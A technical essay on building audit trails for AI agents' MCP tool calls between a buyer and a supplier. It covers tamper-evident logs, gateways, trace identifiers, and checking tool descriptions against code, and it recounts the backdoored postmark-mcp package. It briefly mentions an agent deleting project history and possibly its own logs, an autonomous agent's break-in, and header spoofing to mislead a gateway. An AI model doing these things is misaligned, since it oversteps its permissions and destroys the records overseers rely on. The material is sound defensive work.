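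Servers must now include with every tool list a lifetime, `ttlMs`, which is the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh. McCaffrey calls it an estimate and not a guarantee, so a supplier that sets a lifetime of an hour may still change the list sooner. A client may also keep using an expired copy if it can't reach the server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the lifetime in the official Python library is zero unless the supplier sets another value. A lifetime of zero means clients should treat the list as out of date as soon as they receive it.

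A fetch can also return an old copy. If the supplier marks its list as public, any relay between the two companies may store it and pass it on to other users, so the buyer could receive text at 12:10 that the relay had fetched at 11:50. Bharti found that similar stale input can be a large problem in practice. Bharti's commercial scanner had assessed 18,543 registry descriptions, and 747 of its verdicts applied to text that was no longer public. In 379 of those cases, the text was already out of date when the scanner assessed it. Outsiders can't check these counts because Bharti hasn't released the scanner's records. For an audit, the buyer should fetch directly from the supplier's server or note that the answer came from a stored copy.

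Notices of change can shorten the period in which it's unclear which description was in force, but under the Model Context Protocol rules of July 2026, a server must not send kinds of notice that the client hasn't requested. A supplier that offers notices should send one when its tools change, but it isn't obliged to, and the client may ignore it. A user of the coding tool Cursor complains in a forum post, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, that its command-line version doesn't fetch the new list until the session restarts. A missing notice is therefore poor evidence that nothing changed, and the buyer still needs regular fetches of the tool list.

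### Assigning the 1,000 calls

Suppose the buyer's client fetches the description before calls 1, 101, 201 and so on, and once more after call 1,000. The server returns version 1, which lets buyers cancel within an hour, for every fetch through the one before call 601. From the fetch before call 701 onwards, it returns version 2, which makes all orders final.

| Calls | Last fetch before them | Next fetch after them | Description in force |
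|---|---|---|---|
| 1–600 | Version 1 | Version 1 | Version 1 |
| 601–700 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Unknown |
| 701–1,000 | Version 2 | Version 2 | Version 2 |

The buyer can assign 600 calls to version 1 and 300 to version 2, but it can't assign the 100 in between. This assumes the supplier didn't change the text and then change it back between two fetches. Without the fetch at the end of the day, calls 901 to 1,000 would be uncertain too.

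If the calls are evenly spaced from 7:00 to 15:00, the uncertain period lasts from 11:48 to 12:36. A change at noon would put 25 of the 100 uncertain calls under version 1 and 75 under version 2, but the buyer can't tell from the snapshots when the change happened. If the client fetched the description before every tenth call, it would need 101 fetches instead of 11, but a single change would leave only ten calls uncertain.

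The buyer knows that its agent used version 1 for those 100 calls, because the host had no other copy until the fetch before call 701. Suppose call 650, at about 12:12, orders the wrong discs and the supplier refuses to cancel. The buyer can show that its agent had received a promise of free cancellation, but not that the supplier was still publishing that promise at the time of the call. The agreement between the two companies determines whether the received text or the published text decides the dispute.

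### Version numbers, hashes and signatures

A version number is the easiest way to identify a description. MCP tool definitions don't have one, but since July 2026 servers should identify themselves, including their software version, in every answer. If the buyer's records show version 2.3 in the answer to call 625 and 2.4 in the answer to call 626, the description probably changed between those answers too. This is only a clue, because the supplier decides when to raise the number and can edit a description without doing so.

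The buyer can compute hashes without the supplier's help, and comparing them detects any difference between two texts that remains after canonicalisation. It doesn't detect a change in the service itself. The supplier could start charging each order twice without changing the description or its hash, and only tests of the service's behaviour would reveal this. When the hash does change, the auditor has to read both texts because, as Bharti points out, a hash cannot distinguish a correction from a rebranding or an attempt to evade checks.

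A hash also doesn't prove who wrote the text. During a dispute, the buyer could invent a generous cancellation rule, hash it and log the result. The encrypted connection to the supplier's server assured the buyer that the text was genuine, but it left no proof that the buyer can show to others. If the buyer sends its hashes to the auditor or a transparency log every evening, it can show that the text existed by that evening, before the dispute began, but still not that it came from the supplier.

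The buyer can prove that a description came from the supplier only if the supplier signed it. The supplier therefore has to protect a signing key and sign each new version. MCP tool definitions have no field for a signature, so the two companies also have to agree on where to put it. The signed statement should include the time from which the version applies. Otherwise the buyer may hold valid signatures on both versions and still not know which one applied to call 650.

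If the supplier signs a statement that version 2 applied from 12:00, the buyer can assign each of the remaining 100 calls to a version. The start time is still the supplier's claim, but the snapshots limit how far it can be wrong. A claimed start of 11:30 would conflict with the fetch at 11:48, which returned version 1.

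## Recording the call and joining the records of different companies

The hash of a description helps an auditor only if the buyer includes it in a record of each call, so the buyer has to decide where to make that record. One option is the agent's runtime, the program that runs the model and acts on its output. Another is a gateway, a relay that the operator controls and that carries the agent's outside calls. The supplier can also keep a record on its own server.

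### Runtime, gateway and service

| Recording point | What it can capture of the 10:04 call | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's runtime | The manager's instruction, the descriptions the model received, its choice of create_order, the answer | Requests that other programs on the machine send, and anything that happens after the request leaves | The buyer's staff, and the agent itself if it can write to the log files |
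| Gateway | Each request and answer that passes through it, with the time | The reason for the order, and calls that take another route | The buyer's staff |
| Supplier's server | Each request that arrives, by whatever route, the order it created, its request to the payment company | The manager's instruction, and requests lost on the way | The supplier's staff |

Only the runtime can connect the order for Branch 12 with the manager's instruction, because the instruction never leaves the buyer's systems. But the runtime is also where an agent can most easily damage the evidence. The agent in Chen and colleagues' constructed case used the developer's permissions to delete a project's history, and it could have deleted a log file the same way. The runtime should therefore send each entry to another machine immediately, using an account that can add entries but not change them.

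A runtime recorder can capture every tool call and still miss much of what happened. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) tested such a recorder on ten scenarios. It captured every expected model call and MCP tool call, but only about 65% of all the evidence listed in the scenarios' definitions, because it doesn't yet cover some kinds of event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also read the documentation of eleven commercial and open-source agent-tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that would reveal a later change to a stored trace.

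A gateway is harder for the agent to tamper with because it runs separately, but it records only the calls that pass through it. The buyer can prevent most calls from bypassing the gateway by blocking direct connections to the internet and keeping the supplier's credential on the gateway. The supplier's server will then refuse requests that the agent sends directly, because they lack the credential.

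Since July 2026, gateways have had less work to do to identify a call. Every MCP request over HTTP must now carry the method, and for a tool call also the tool's name, in its headers:

```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_order
```

Before the Model Context Protocol added a header for the tool's name, a gateway had to parse the whole body of a request to find it, as the project noted when it proposed the headers. The protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires a server that reads the body to reject a request whose headers disagree with it. Otherwise an agent could put get_quote in the header and create_order in the body, and the gateway would log a price enquiry instead of an order. Older versions of the protocol lack this check, so a gateway that relies on headers should refuse requests that use those versions.

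However, the headers are not enough for an audit. They leave out the quantity and the address unless the supplier has marked those inputs for copying. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* points out that they also don't identify the caller. The buyer's gateway should log the body and the identity of the agent that connected to it. The gateway has to decrypt the connection even to read the headers, because HTTPS encrypts them along with the body.

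If the buyer can set up only one recording point of its own, the gateway is the better place to establish what the agent called. An auditor who also has the runtime's record can check whether the agent had permission. Neither record shows what the supplier did with the request.

### How current conventions name and trace a call

Records from different programs are easier to compare if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software, provides these for MCP. It divides a task into spans, which are timed records of single steps, and all spans with the same trace ID form a trace. The 10:04 call would appear like this:

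| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Span name | `tools/call create_order` |
| `mcp.method.name` | `tools/call` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `create_order` |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` |

Programmers have already adapted existing software to these names, for example in the code change *Align telemetry with OpenTelemetry MCP semantic conventions* (2026). But the names aren't final. Greptime (2026), a database company, traces the MCP conventions to version 1.39 of OpenTelemetry's conventions, and notes that version 1.41 required the name of a tool-execution span to include the tool's name. OpenTelemetry has since moved the MCP fields to a separate repository, according to its attribute list *MCP*. In August 2026, the monitoring company OpenObserve still described them as at the "Development" stage, meaning they may change.

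An auditor can miss records when a field is renamed. Version 1.37 of the conventions replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the new name in an old log would find nothing. The buyer should store the version number of the conventions with each day's log.

MCP has a fixed place for the trace identifier. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), it travels in the request's `_meta` part under the key `traceparent`. In shortened form, the order for Branch 12 might look like this:

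```json
{
  "id": 417,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_order",
    "arguments": {
      "part_number": "BD-2210",
      "quantity": 1,
      "delivery_address": "Branch 12"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-a1f04c7e92d35b6887e0c4419d2f6b3e-5d8c01b7e94a2f63-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The value follows Trace Context, a W3C standard. It starts with the format version (00), followed by the 32-character trace ID and the 16-character ID of the span that sent the request. The final 01 means that the sender may have recorded this step. Two related keys, `tracestate` and `baggage`, carry additional data.

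Some MCP software already used these keys before July 2026. The Model Context Protocol project wrote them into the specification because other programmers might have chosen a different name, such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`. The buyer would then send the identifier under one name while the supplier's server looked for it under another, and the trace would break between the two companies.

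Sending a trace identifier is optional, though, and a supplier can receive one without storing it or passing it on to the payment company. The buyer also has to check its own settings, because operators of busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. At a sampling rate of 1%, the buyer would have records of about ten of its 1,000 calls, which may be enough to find a slow server but not for an audit.

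The buyer also needs to record the outcome correctly. When a tool fails, an MCP server normally returns an ordinary response with `isError` set to true rather than a protocol error. OpenObserve warns that monitoring can miss such failures. If the supplier refuses an order because the part is out of stock, a gateway that looks only for protocol errors will log the call as a success.

### The IETF draft and its four record types

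OpenTelemetry's fields describe a technical operation but don't record who authorised it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz designed their audit architecture to add this information. Version 01 of their draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), replaced the May version on 7 September and is valid until 11 March 2027.

It is still an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF. On 6 July, the IETF declined *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kuehlewind, 2026), a request for a session to form a working group on the subject. A competing individual draft, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), proposes a fixed JSON format with a hash chain and optional signatures. A company that adopts either format now should expect to convert its records later.

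Kuehlewind and Birkholz distinguish three acting roles: the user (the agent's owner), the agent, and the external service or tool. Each records its own part. Auditing services then store the records, attest to where they came from, and enter them in a transparency log. The auditor reads the results. One company may take on several roles, but their draft calls for an auditing service that is separate from the parties it records.

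The draft defines four types of record:

| Record type | What it captures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals | The manager tells the agent to keep every branch supplied |
| Action | A call to a tool or service | The agent calls create_order at 10:04 |
| Delegation | Who gives authority to whom, with its scope and limits | The manager authorises the agent to order parts for up to €90 per order |
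| Authorization transition | A change in what someone may do | At 13:00 the manager raises the limit to €120 |

An auditor needs the fourth type because permissions change during the day. An order for €110 would exceed the agent's authority at 12:50 but not at 13:10. If the buyer stored only the current limit, an order placed at either time would seem permitted in the evening. The auditor can find the limit that applied at any moment by replaying the changes in sequence.

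The draft is unclear about who writes an action record. In its overview, the agent writes action records and the service writes separate "service records". But the definition of the type places the action record at the boundary where the action took effect, which for create_order is the supplier's server. The simplest reading for the example is that the buyer's gateway writes an action record and the supplier writes a service record with the same identifiers.

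A shared audit context connects the different companies' records. It contains a trace identifier, a reference to the event that led to the current one, the acting party and the party it acts for. It can also contain the chain of delegation and the current permissions. Requests carry the context from company to company, so no central body has to match the records as they are created. W3C's Trace Context covers only the identifiers, so Kuehlewind and Birkholz want to extend it.

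They propose sending the context either in new HTTP headers, such as `Audit-Trace-ID`, or inside the access token, the credential that the supplier's server checks. If the issuer signs the token, the agent cannot alter the context inside it. But an access token often covers many calls. A token valid for one hour would cover about 125 of the buyer's orders, so each call would still need its own identifier.

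Version 01 also adds an option for agents to exchange records directly. Each agent keeps its own store and sends its records to the other agent's store over their existing connection. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that this requires more trust than an independent store does, because the party that runs the agent also runs the store. Even so, two companies that hold copies of each other's records from the time of the call can detect a later edit by comparing them.

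### An action record for create_order

The sample action record in the draft lists the service, the operation and the permission, but not the inputs, the result, or the description and terms under which the call took place. The record below follows the sample as far as `authorization`. Everything under `additions` was added for this example and is not in the draft.

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-0417",
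  "trace_id": "a1f04c7e92d35b6887e0c4419d2f6b3e",
  "parent_id": "int-0001",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-24T10:04:07+01:00",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "stock-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "repair-shops" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "mcp.parts-supplier.example",
    "operation": "create_order"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["repair-shops", "purchasing-manager", "stock-agent"],
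  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["orders.create"],
    "expires_at": "2026-11-24T15:00:00+01:00"
  },
  "additions": {
    "span_id": "5d8c01b7e94a2f63",
    "description_hash": "sha256:9f3a...",
    "description_fetched_at": "2026-11-24T09:24:00+01:00",
    "terms_hash": "sha256:c41b...",
    "annotations": {
      "readOnlyHint": false,
      "destructiveHint": false,
      "idempotentHint": false,
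      "openWorldHint": true
    },
    "quantity_unit": "axle set of two",
    "input_hash": "sha256:70de...",
    "result_hash": "sha256:e882...",
    "is_error": false
  }
}
```

With this record, an auditor can answer most of the questions that "create_order, success" left open. `parent_id` points to the manager's instruction, and the €90 limit is in the delegation record with the same trace ID. The two contract hashes point to the saved description and terms. `description_fetched_at` shows that the description was 40 minutes old at the time of the call, so the auditor knows to check the next fetch too. The annotations are also in the saved description, but having a copy in the record lets an auditor quickly find all calls to tools that aren't safe to repeat.

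The unit of quantity comes from the supplier's written description, so someone at the buying company has to enter it by hand when the description changes. If a language model extracts the unit instead, the record should show this, because the model could misread the text.

The record holds only hashes of the inputs and the result, much as Kuehlewind and Birkholz advise referring to a tool's output by hash. The buyer keeps the full texts in a separate store with tighter access. When the retention period ends, the buyer can delete a delivery address from that store without changing the audit record. An auditor can then check a copy of the address from someone else against the hash, but can't recover the address from the hash.

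### Hash chains and outside witnesses

The buyer writes these records itself and could edit them before an audit. Brian Kuan's open-source package halo-record, which Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes, makes such edits easier to detect. It runs inside the agent and adds one line to a hash-chained log for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. In simplified form:

**hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ followed by rₙ)**

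Here rₙ is the text of record n and hₙ is its hash. Swapping two records breaks the chain, as editing one does.

The chain of hashes does not break if a record is never written. For example, if the software doesn't record the 600th call, the record of the 601st call includes the hash of the record of the 599th.

The owner of a log can delete or edit a record and then recompute the hashes so that the chain still looks intact. Help Net Security acknowledges this for deletions but overstates the chain's protection by saying it still proves that nobody altered a record. Without an outside copy, the chain protects mainly against accidents and against people who can change one entry but not the rest of the file.

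Signing the log doesn't solve this problem if the buyer holds the key. Seyedkazemi Ardebili added signatures, trusted timestamps and an append-only log to *NovaFabric*, but acknowledges that whoever controls the signing key can still sign a false record that no later check will detect.

An outside witness makes later changes detectable by regularly storing the number of records and the latest hash. Suppose a buyer records 125 calls an hour and sends the witness both values every hour. At noon the witness stores "625 records" and the hash of record 625. If the buyer deletes record 600 that evening and recomputes the chain, the hash at position 625 will no longer match the one the witness stored. The buyer can still rewrite anything recorded since the last report, which is up to 125 calls. Reporting every ten minutes would reduce that to about 21.

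The witness has to be independent of the buyer, or the supplier has no reason to trust it. Kuan's argument for this is sound, but he has a commercial interest in it because he plans to fund his project by selling a hosted witness service. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design uses a transparency log as the witness, and they suggest using several logs when one might be compromised.

A witness cannot detect a call that the buyer never recorded, because it can count only records, not calls. To find such a call, an auditor needs a record from another party that saw it.

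### Joining the buyer's and the supplier's logs

The supplier's log can serve as that second record. To join the two logs, the auditor takes each gateway entry and looks for a supplier entry with the same trace ID and span ID. The auditor then lists what remains on both sides. In the example, the result is:

| | Gateway's log | Supplier's log |
|---|---|---|
| Entries with a match | 985 | 985 |
| Entries without a match | 15 | 6 |
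| Total | 1,000 | 991 |

An auditor should report the 985 matches, the 15 entries found only in the buyer's records and the 6 found only in the supplier's. The totals differ by only nine, even though 21 entries have no counterpart. A match rate of 98.5% would also mislead, because it counts only the buyer's entries and leaves out the supplier's six extra ones. The 21 unmatched entries could come from lost requests, missing records or calls that bypassed the gateway, and the join alone can't show which.

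The auditor should also check the 985 matches, because two entries with the same identifiers may record different quantities or prices. This means comparing the hashes of the inputs and then the results. Even if both match, the supplier may not have shipped the parts.

Joining the records leaves an auditor much less to read. At one minute per entry, reading the buyer's 1,000 calls would take almost 17 hours, but reading only the unmatched entries would take 21 minutes. Kuan told Help Net Security that the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which an autonomous agent carried out, involved roughly 17,600 actions over five days. He said Hugging Face found it impractical to reconstruct the actions by hand and could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

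**Shared identifiers.** The supplier has to store the `traceparent` value it receives. A gateway that takes part in tracing may replace the span ID with its own, so the buyer should log the value that leaves the gateway. The names in the optional fields `clientInfo` and `serverInfo` can't replace these identifiers or prove who sent a request, because each side fills in its own and MCP doesn't verify them. The supplier should also record which credential the caller used.

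If the supplier didn't store the trace identifiers, the auditor can try to match the entries by credential, tool, inputs and time. This works for unusual orders. But if Branches 12 and 14 each order one set of the same discs within a minute and the supplier's log leaves out the address, the auditor can't tell which order came from which branch.

**Clocks.** The calls are on average 28.8 seconds apart. If the supplier's clock is 40 seconds fast, a program that pairs entries by the nearest time will match most calls with the wrong entry. Time zones can produce larger errors. If the buyer asks for a November log from 7:00 to 15:00 Central European Time and the supplier exports those hours in universal time, the export would begin an hour late and the first 125 calls would seem to be missing.

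Once the auditor has matched some entries by identifier, they can estimate the difference between the clocks. The supplier must have received the request after the gateway sent it and before the gateway got the answer. If the gateway sent the request at time a and received the answer at time b, and the supplier's clock showed s when the request arrived, the supplier's clock was ahead by between s − b and s − a. For example, if the gateway sends a request at 10:04:07.0 and receives the answer at 10:04:08.2, and the supplier records the request's arrival at 10:04:47.5, the supplier's clock is between 39.3 and 40.5 seconds ahead. Other matched calls narrow the range, provided the difference stays constant during the day.

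One order can produce several requests if the connection breaks or the server sends back a question. The buyer can link these requests by starting a new trace for each order. A repeated request then has the same trace ID but a new span ID and request ID. The auditor groups requests by trace ID, so an order with one question from the server counts as one call.

The auditor also has to count the order numbers in each group, because grouping can hide duplicate orders. MCP itself won't prevent duplicates. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". The supplier could add an input for a purchase reference that the buyer chooses, and refuse to create a second order with the same reference.

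Joining the records is a shared task, and no one is automatically responsible for it. Developers of agents, the companies that deploy them, cloud providers and open-source projects each control part of the system, and none of them can produce the whole trail. In the example, the buyer is best placed to organise the work because its agent starts the trace and it holds the manager's instruction. It needs the supplier to agree to store the identifiers, keep them for a fixed time and release the matching entries. To include the payment company's record, the supplier would also have to agree to pass the identifier on to that company.

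### Keeping trace identifiers from exposing the buyer

The identifier that lets an auditor join records also lets other companies join them. Suppose the buyer's agent used one trace ID all day for the parts supplier, a courier and a tool rental firm. If those companies compared their logs, they could work out that they had the same customer and learn more about its business. Kuehlewind and Birkholz treat this as a serious risk and add that the audit context can reveal how large a workflow is, how its steps fit together and who took part in it earlier. A delegation chain could also give the supplier the purchasing manager's name, which the supplier doesn't need.

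They propose several remedies:

- The buyer can use a different identifier for each service and keep the table that connects them. The supplier and the courier then have no common value to compare.
- The buyer can encrypt the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. This suits services that don't need to link the calls themselves.
- The buyer can replace the delegation chain with an opaque value when a request leaves the company, and keep the key to it in its own audit store.
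- The parties can register only a hash of a record in a transparency log and hold the content elsewhere. The entry still reveals that something happened at that time.

These remedies make the auditor more dependent on the buyer. If the buyer loses the table of identifiers, nobody can join the records. If it edits the table, it can hide a link or invent one. The buyer should therefore protect the table with the same hash chain and outside witness as the rest of its log.

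A new trace ID for each order removes much of the problem, because the supplier can't use it to link orders. The supplier will still recognise the buyer by its credential and account, which it needs for billing. The buyer should also keep names and spending limits out of `baggage`, since software may forward that data to every company further along the chain.

An input hash hides an address only if outsiders can't guess the inputs. Anyone who knows the buyer's branches and the supplier's catalogue could hash every plausible order until one matched. To prevent this, the buyer can add a long random value to the inputs before hashing them, store that value with the full text and give it only to the auditor. The supplier's hash of the plain inputs will then differ from the buyer's, so the auditor has to compare the inputs themselves or give the supplier the random value for each disputed call.

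## Checking whether the service does what its description says

A match between the buyer's log and the supplier's shows that a request arrived, but not that create_order did what its description promised. How much of the promise the buyer can check from its own side varies from claim to claim:

| Claim | Can the caller check it? | Who could settle the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has the published format | Yes, on every call | Nobody else needed |
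| The answer arrives within two seconds | Yes, at its own end of the connection | The supplier, for the time its server took |
| `quantity` counts axle sets of two | Yes, once the parcel arrives | Nobody else needed |
| One call creates one order and one charge | Largely, from the order list, the parcels and the bank statement | The supplier and the payment company |
| get_quote only reads data | Partly: it can see its own orders and balance | The supplier, for the rest of its database |
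| A particular language model wrote the answer | Partly, with a statistical test on many answers | The company that runs the model |
| The supplier doesn't retain or share the delivery address | No, although planted data can expose a breach | The supplier, or someone with access to its systems |

Skene, Skene and colleagues (2007), in *The monitorability of service-level agreements for application-service provision*, studied this problem for contracts that make a provider pay a penalty, for example for slow responses. Such a penalty is useless if the other party can't tell when it is due, so they devised a way to analyse which parties can monitor which promises. For response times in a scenario with three roles, even the best set of contracts they found was at most "mutually monitorable", meaning that both parties to a contract can take measurements but must then reconcile them.

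Suppose the buyer measures 2.1 seconds for the 10:04 call and the supplier measures 1.9. Both may be honest, because clocks and networks are imprecise. Skene and colleagues propose agreeing a limit on how inaccurate a party's reports may be, and using a statistical test to check whether the party stays within it. One gap of 0.2 seconds proves little, but a thousand gaps beyond the agreed limit, all in the supplier's favour, are hard to attribute to chance. This approach works only when both sides can observe whether a promise is kept, so it can't cover what happens to a stored address, which the buyer never observes.

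### Comparing the description with the code

If a tool's source code is available, an auditor can compare the description with the program itself. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, did this for thousands of tools. They treat a tool as a pair (D, C). D is everything the language model can see, namely the tool's name, input schema and written description, and C is the code, which the model can't see. Φ stands for what the tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, each as claimed and as actually implemented. A description-code inconsistency exists if

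**Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim**

A tool doesn't match its description if its function differs from the claimed one, or if running it has an effect that the description doesn't disclose. The check for undisclosed effects doesn't penalize warnings about effects that never occur, so a supplier can pass this check by warning of every effect it can think of.

Shi and colleagues divide these inconsistencies into seven subtypes. The examples below are invented and, unless they give another wording, assume that the supplier describes get_quote as "Returns our price for a part":

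| Subtype | Formal condition | What get_quote might do |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Φ_claim ⊂ Φ_act | It also collects prices from other dealers and mixes them in |
| Overclaimed functionality | Φ_act ⊂ Φ_claim | The description promises partner warehouses' prices too, but the code only looks up the supplier's own |
| Misclaimed functionality | Φ_claim ∩ Φ_act = ∅ | It cancels an order |
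| Ambiguous functionality | No single Φ_claim | The description reads "Handles parts", so its function is anyone's guess |
| Resource overconsumption | An undisclosed effect costs more than a threshold τ | It rebuilds the whole catalogue index for every quote |
| State mutation | An undisclosed effect changes stored data or settings | It reserves the part in the buyer's name |
| Data leakage | An undisclosed effect sends sensitive data outside | It tells an advertising firm which part the buyer asked about |

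DCIChecker, a program that analyzes code without running it, first has to find the code behind each description. Programmers register tools in several ways, and the function that receives a call often passes work to other functions. DCIChecker follows these internal calls three levels deep and collects the functions they reach. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests, along with their inputs when it can determine them.

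DCIChecker then gives the description and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two questions. The direct question is whether the description and code are consistent, and the reverse question is whether they are inconsistent. Each answer must include reasons and, if it reports a mismatch, a subtype. If the answers agree on the label and any subtype, DCIChecker accepts the result. Otherwise, it gives the model both sets of reasons and prompts it to decide.

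The two questions are there because language models tend to go along with the way a question is framed. The effect is large in the results for 400 real tools that the researchers checked by hand:

| Method | Precision: share of flagged tools that are inconsistent | Recall: share of inconsistent tools that it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Reverse question only | 78.8% | 100% |
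| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

Of the 400 tools, 153 needed arbitration. In a second test, on constructed examples, the full method found 263 of 280 mismatches, and 14 of the 17 it missed involved ambiguous descriptions.

The recall of 97.5% overstates how well DCIChecker would do in everyday use. The sample contained 200 tools it had labeled inconsistent and 200 it had labeled consistent, but in the full collection it labeled about eight in nine consistent. Five of the 200 tools labeled consistent in the sample were actually inconsistent. If the same 2.5% of the 15,123 tools labeled consistent in the full collection were inconsistent, DCIChecker missed about 380 inconsistent tools and correctly flagged about 1,830, a recall of roughly 83%. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but an auditor should plan with the lower figure.

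The full collection had 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the tools (9.93%), or 11.2% of those that had a description to compare, which excludes 2,170 tools. Flagged tools appeared on 775 servers (35%), but 60% of them were on the 183 servers that had three or more. The most common subtype was overclaiming, at 35.4%, and the three kinds of undisclosed effect together made up 24.8%.

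Some of the mismatches would matter a great deal to a buyer. One tool's description says the user must approve an order before the tool submits it to a trading platform, but the code submits it immediately. Another tool is described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploads them to an outside service. The study doesn't establish how many of the mismatches were deliberate, and outdated or overly optimistic documentation could explain many.

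Smaller errors can be expensive too. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found wrong parameter meanings on 3,449 of 10,831 MCP servers. An error of this kind can turn an order for two brake discs into an order for four. On 3,093 servers, some tool descriptions didn't explain what the tool returns. Among servers that did the same work, the model had a 72% chance of choosing one that met the paper's quality standard for descriptions, against a baseline of 20%. The model can't see the code, so it might choose a server with a well-written but false description just as often.

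### The extra line in postmark-mcp

An auditor who has checked one version of a program still has to check the next. The package postmark-mcp let agents send e-mail through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Koi Security, which exposed the package, reports that the package's developer copied the code of Postmark's official server and published it under the same name on npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked as they should, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the developer a blind copy of every outgoing e-mail. The tool still sent e-mail as advertised, so users had little reason to notice. This was data leakage, in the terms of the description-code study.

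ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version of postmark-mcp to 17 September 2025. Koi Security published its report eight days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 total downloads, which isn't a count of victims, and says the developer uploaded the package on 15 September. If both dates are right, the fifteen clean versions lasted only two days, which is hard to reconcile with Koi's account of a tool that developers had come to rely on every day.

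Hashing the tool's description would have revealed nothing if the developer left the text unchanged. Comparing the code in versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have exposed the line immediately, and anyone could have done this because users installed the package on their own machines. If the developer had offered the tool as a hosted service, outsiders would have had no code to compare.

### How reliable automated scanners are

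Few buyers will read the code of every new version, and several scanners are meant to do it for them. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, tested how reliable these scanners are. They collected 64,611 different MCP servers in a dataset called MCPZoo and used AI agents to install and repair them until more than 37,000 ran. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, which is too many for the warnings to help a buyer choose between two suppliers. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners' results were also inconsistent with one another.

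A scanner's reliability depends heavily on what it looks for. In a hand-checked sample of 294 alerts from Kraishan's own scanner, 56% were correct. The figure was 93% for dependencies without a fixed version, which a program can recognise from a single line. It was only 17% for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the server, because detecting it would require tracing where a value ends up.

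Scanners also miss a lot. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that the scanner mcp-scan detected only four of 120 purpose-built malicious servers. That test is over a year old, and the scanner may have improved since. *After the Party* (2026) is newer, but it covers add-on skills for the agent OpenClaw rather than MCP servers. Three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of 61,990 skills, or 38%. After weighting, the study's reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the cases that none of the three scanners had flagged.

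General security scanners aren't designed to check a service's description against its code. In the description-code study, the scanner Agent Scan flagged 50 of 197 confirmed mismatches and the code checker Semgrep flagged 5. DCIChecker found 192, but the comparison favours it, since those mismatches were in the sample only because it had flagged them. Even so, a clean security scan isn't evidence that a description is accurate. An alert is still a useful reason to inspect a particular piece of code.

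### How much of the registry an auditor can inspect

DCIChecker needs source code, but a growing share of MCP servers have nothing to install. Afsar counted every server in the official registry on 14 July and again on 22 August 2026. Between the counts, remote-only servers, which offer a network address but no package, rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of the registry. Servers distributed through npm, the ones Afsar's test program could start locally, grew from 5,804 to 7,414 but fell from 35.1% to 30.7% of the total. Afsar cautions that two counts don't establish a trend.

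A remote-only server may still have public source code. Kraishan could fetch code for 66.3% of the registry's servers in August. But a public repository doesn't prove what a remote server runs, and only the supplier knows which version of create_order handled the 10:04 call. Padilla points out that the deployed program can differ from the public code because of its version, additional software around it or the operator's settings.

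Source inspection will settle fewer disputes if the move to remote servers continues, and it is already of little use to the buyer in the example. An ordering system has to run on the supplier's machines because the supplier holds the stock and the order database. The buyer can ask for the code but will usually have to test the service from outside.

### Testing a closed service from outside

An outside test can only check the claims a description makes, and many descriptions make few. In Afsar's random sample of 400 packages, 195 ran. These offered 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of the tools had none of the hints that mark a tool as read-only or safe to repeat. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 gave hints for every tool and 122 gave none. The input schemas were much better, with no fatal errors.

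The 58.8% figure may not hold for MCP as a whole. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that 82% of 1,856 tools lacked annotations. The tools came from 100 GitHub projects picked from a list ranked by popularity. Popularity alone can't explain the difference, because Afsar's own hand-picked sample, which leaned towards well-known servers, had only 41.5% without hints.

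If a tool declares an output schema, the buyer's client can count the responses that don't fit it, but only 234 of the 1,856 GitHub tools declared one. For other tools, the buyer can write its own schema from past responses. A mismatch then shows that the service has changed, but not that the supplier has broken a promise.

To test whether get_quote only reads data, the buyer needs a test account on the supplier's system. The buyer saves everything the account shows, such as orders, balance, reserved parts and stored addresses, then calls get_quote a hundred times and saves everything again. Some data may change without any calls, so the buyer should also compare the account before and after an hour in which it makes none. If a reserved part appears after the calls but not after the hour without them, get_quote probably isn't read-only. If nothing changes, the tool may still have written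 to tables that the account doesn't show.

The same method works for create_order. One call should add one order and lower the balance by the price. If the supplier claims the call is idempotent, the buyer can repeat it with the same inputs and check that there is still only one order.

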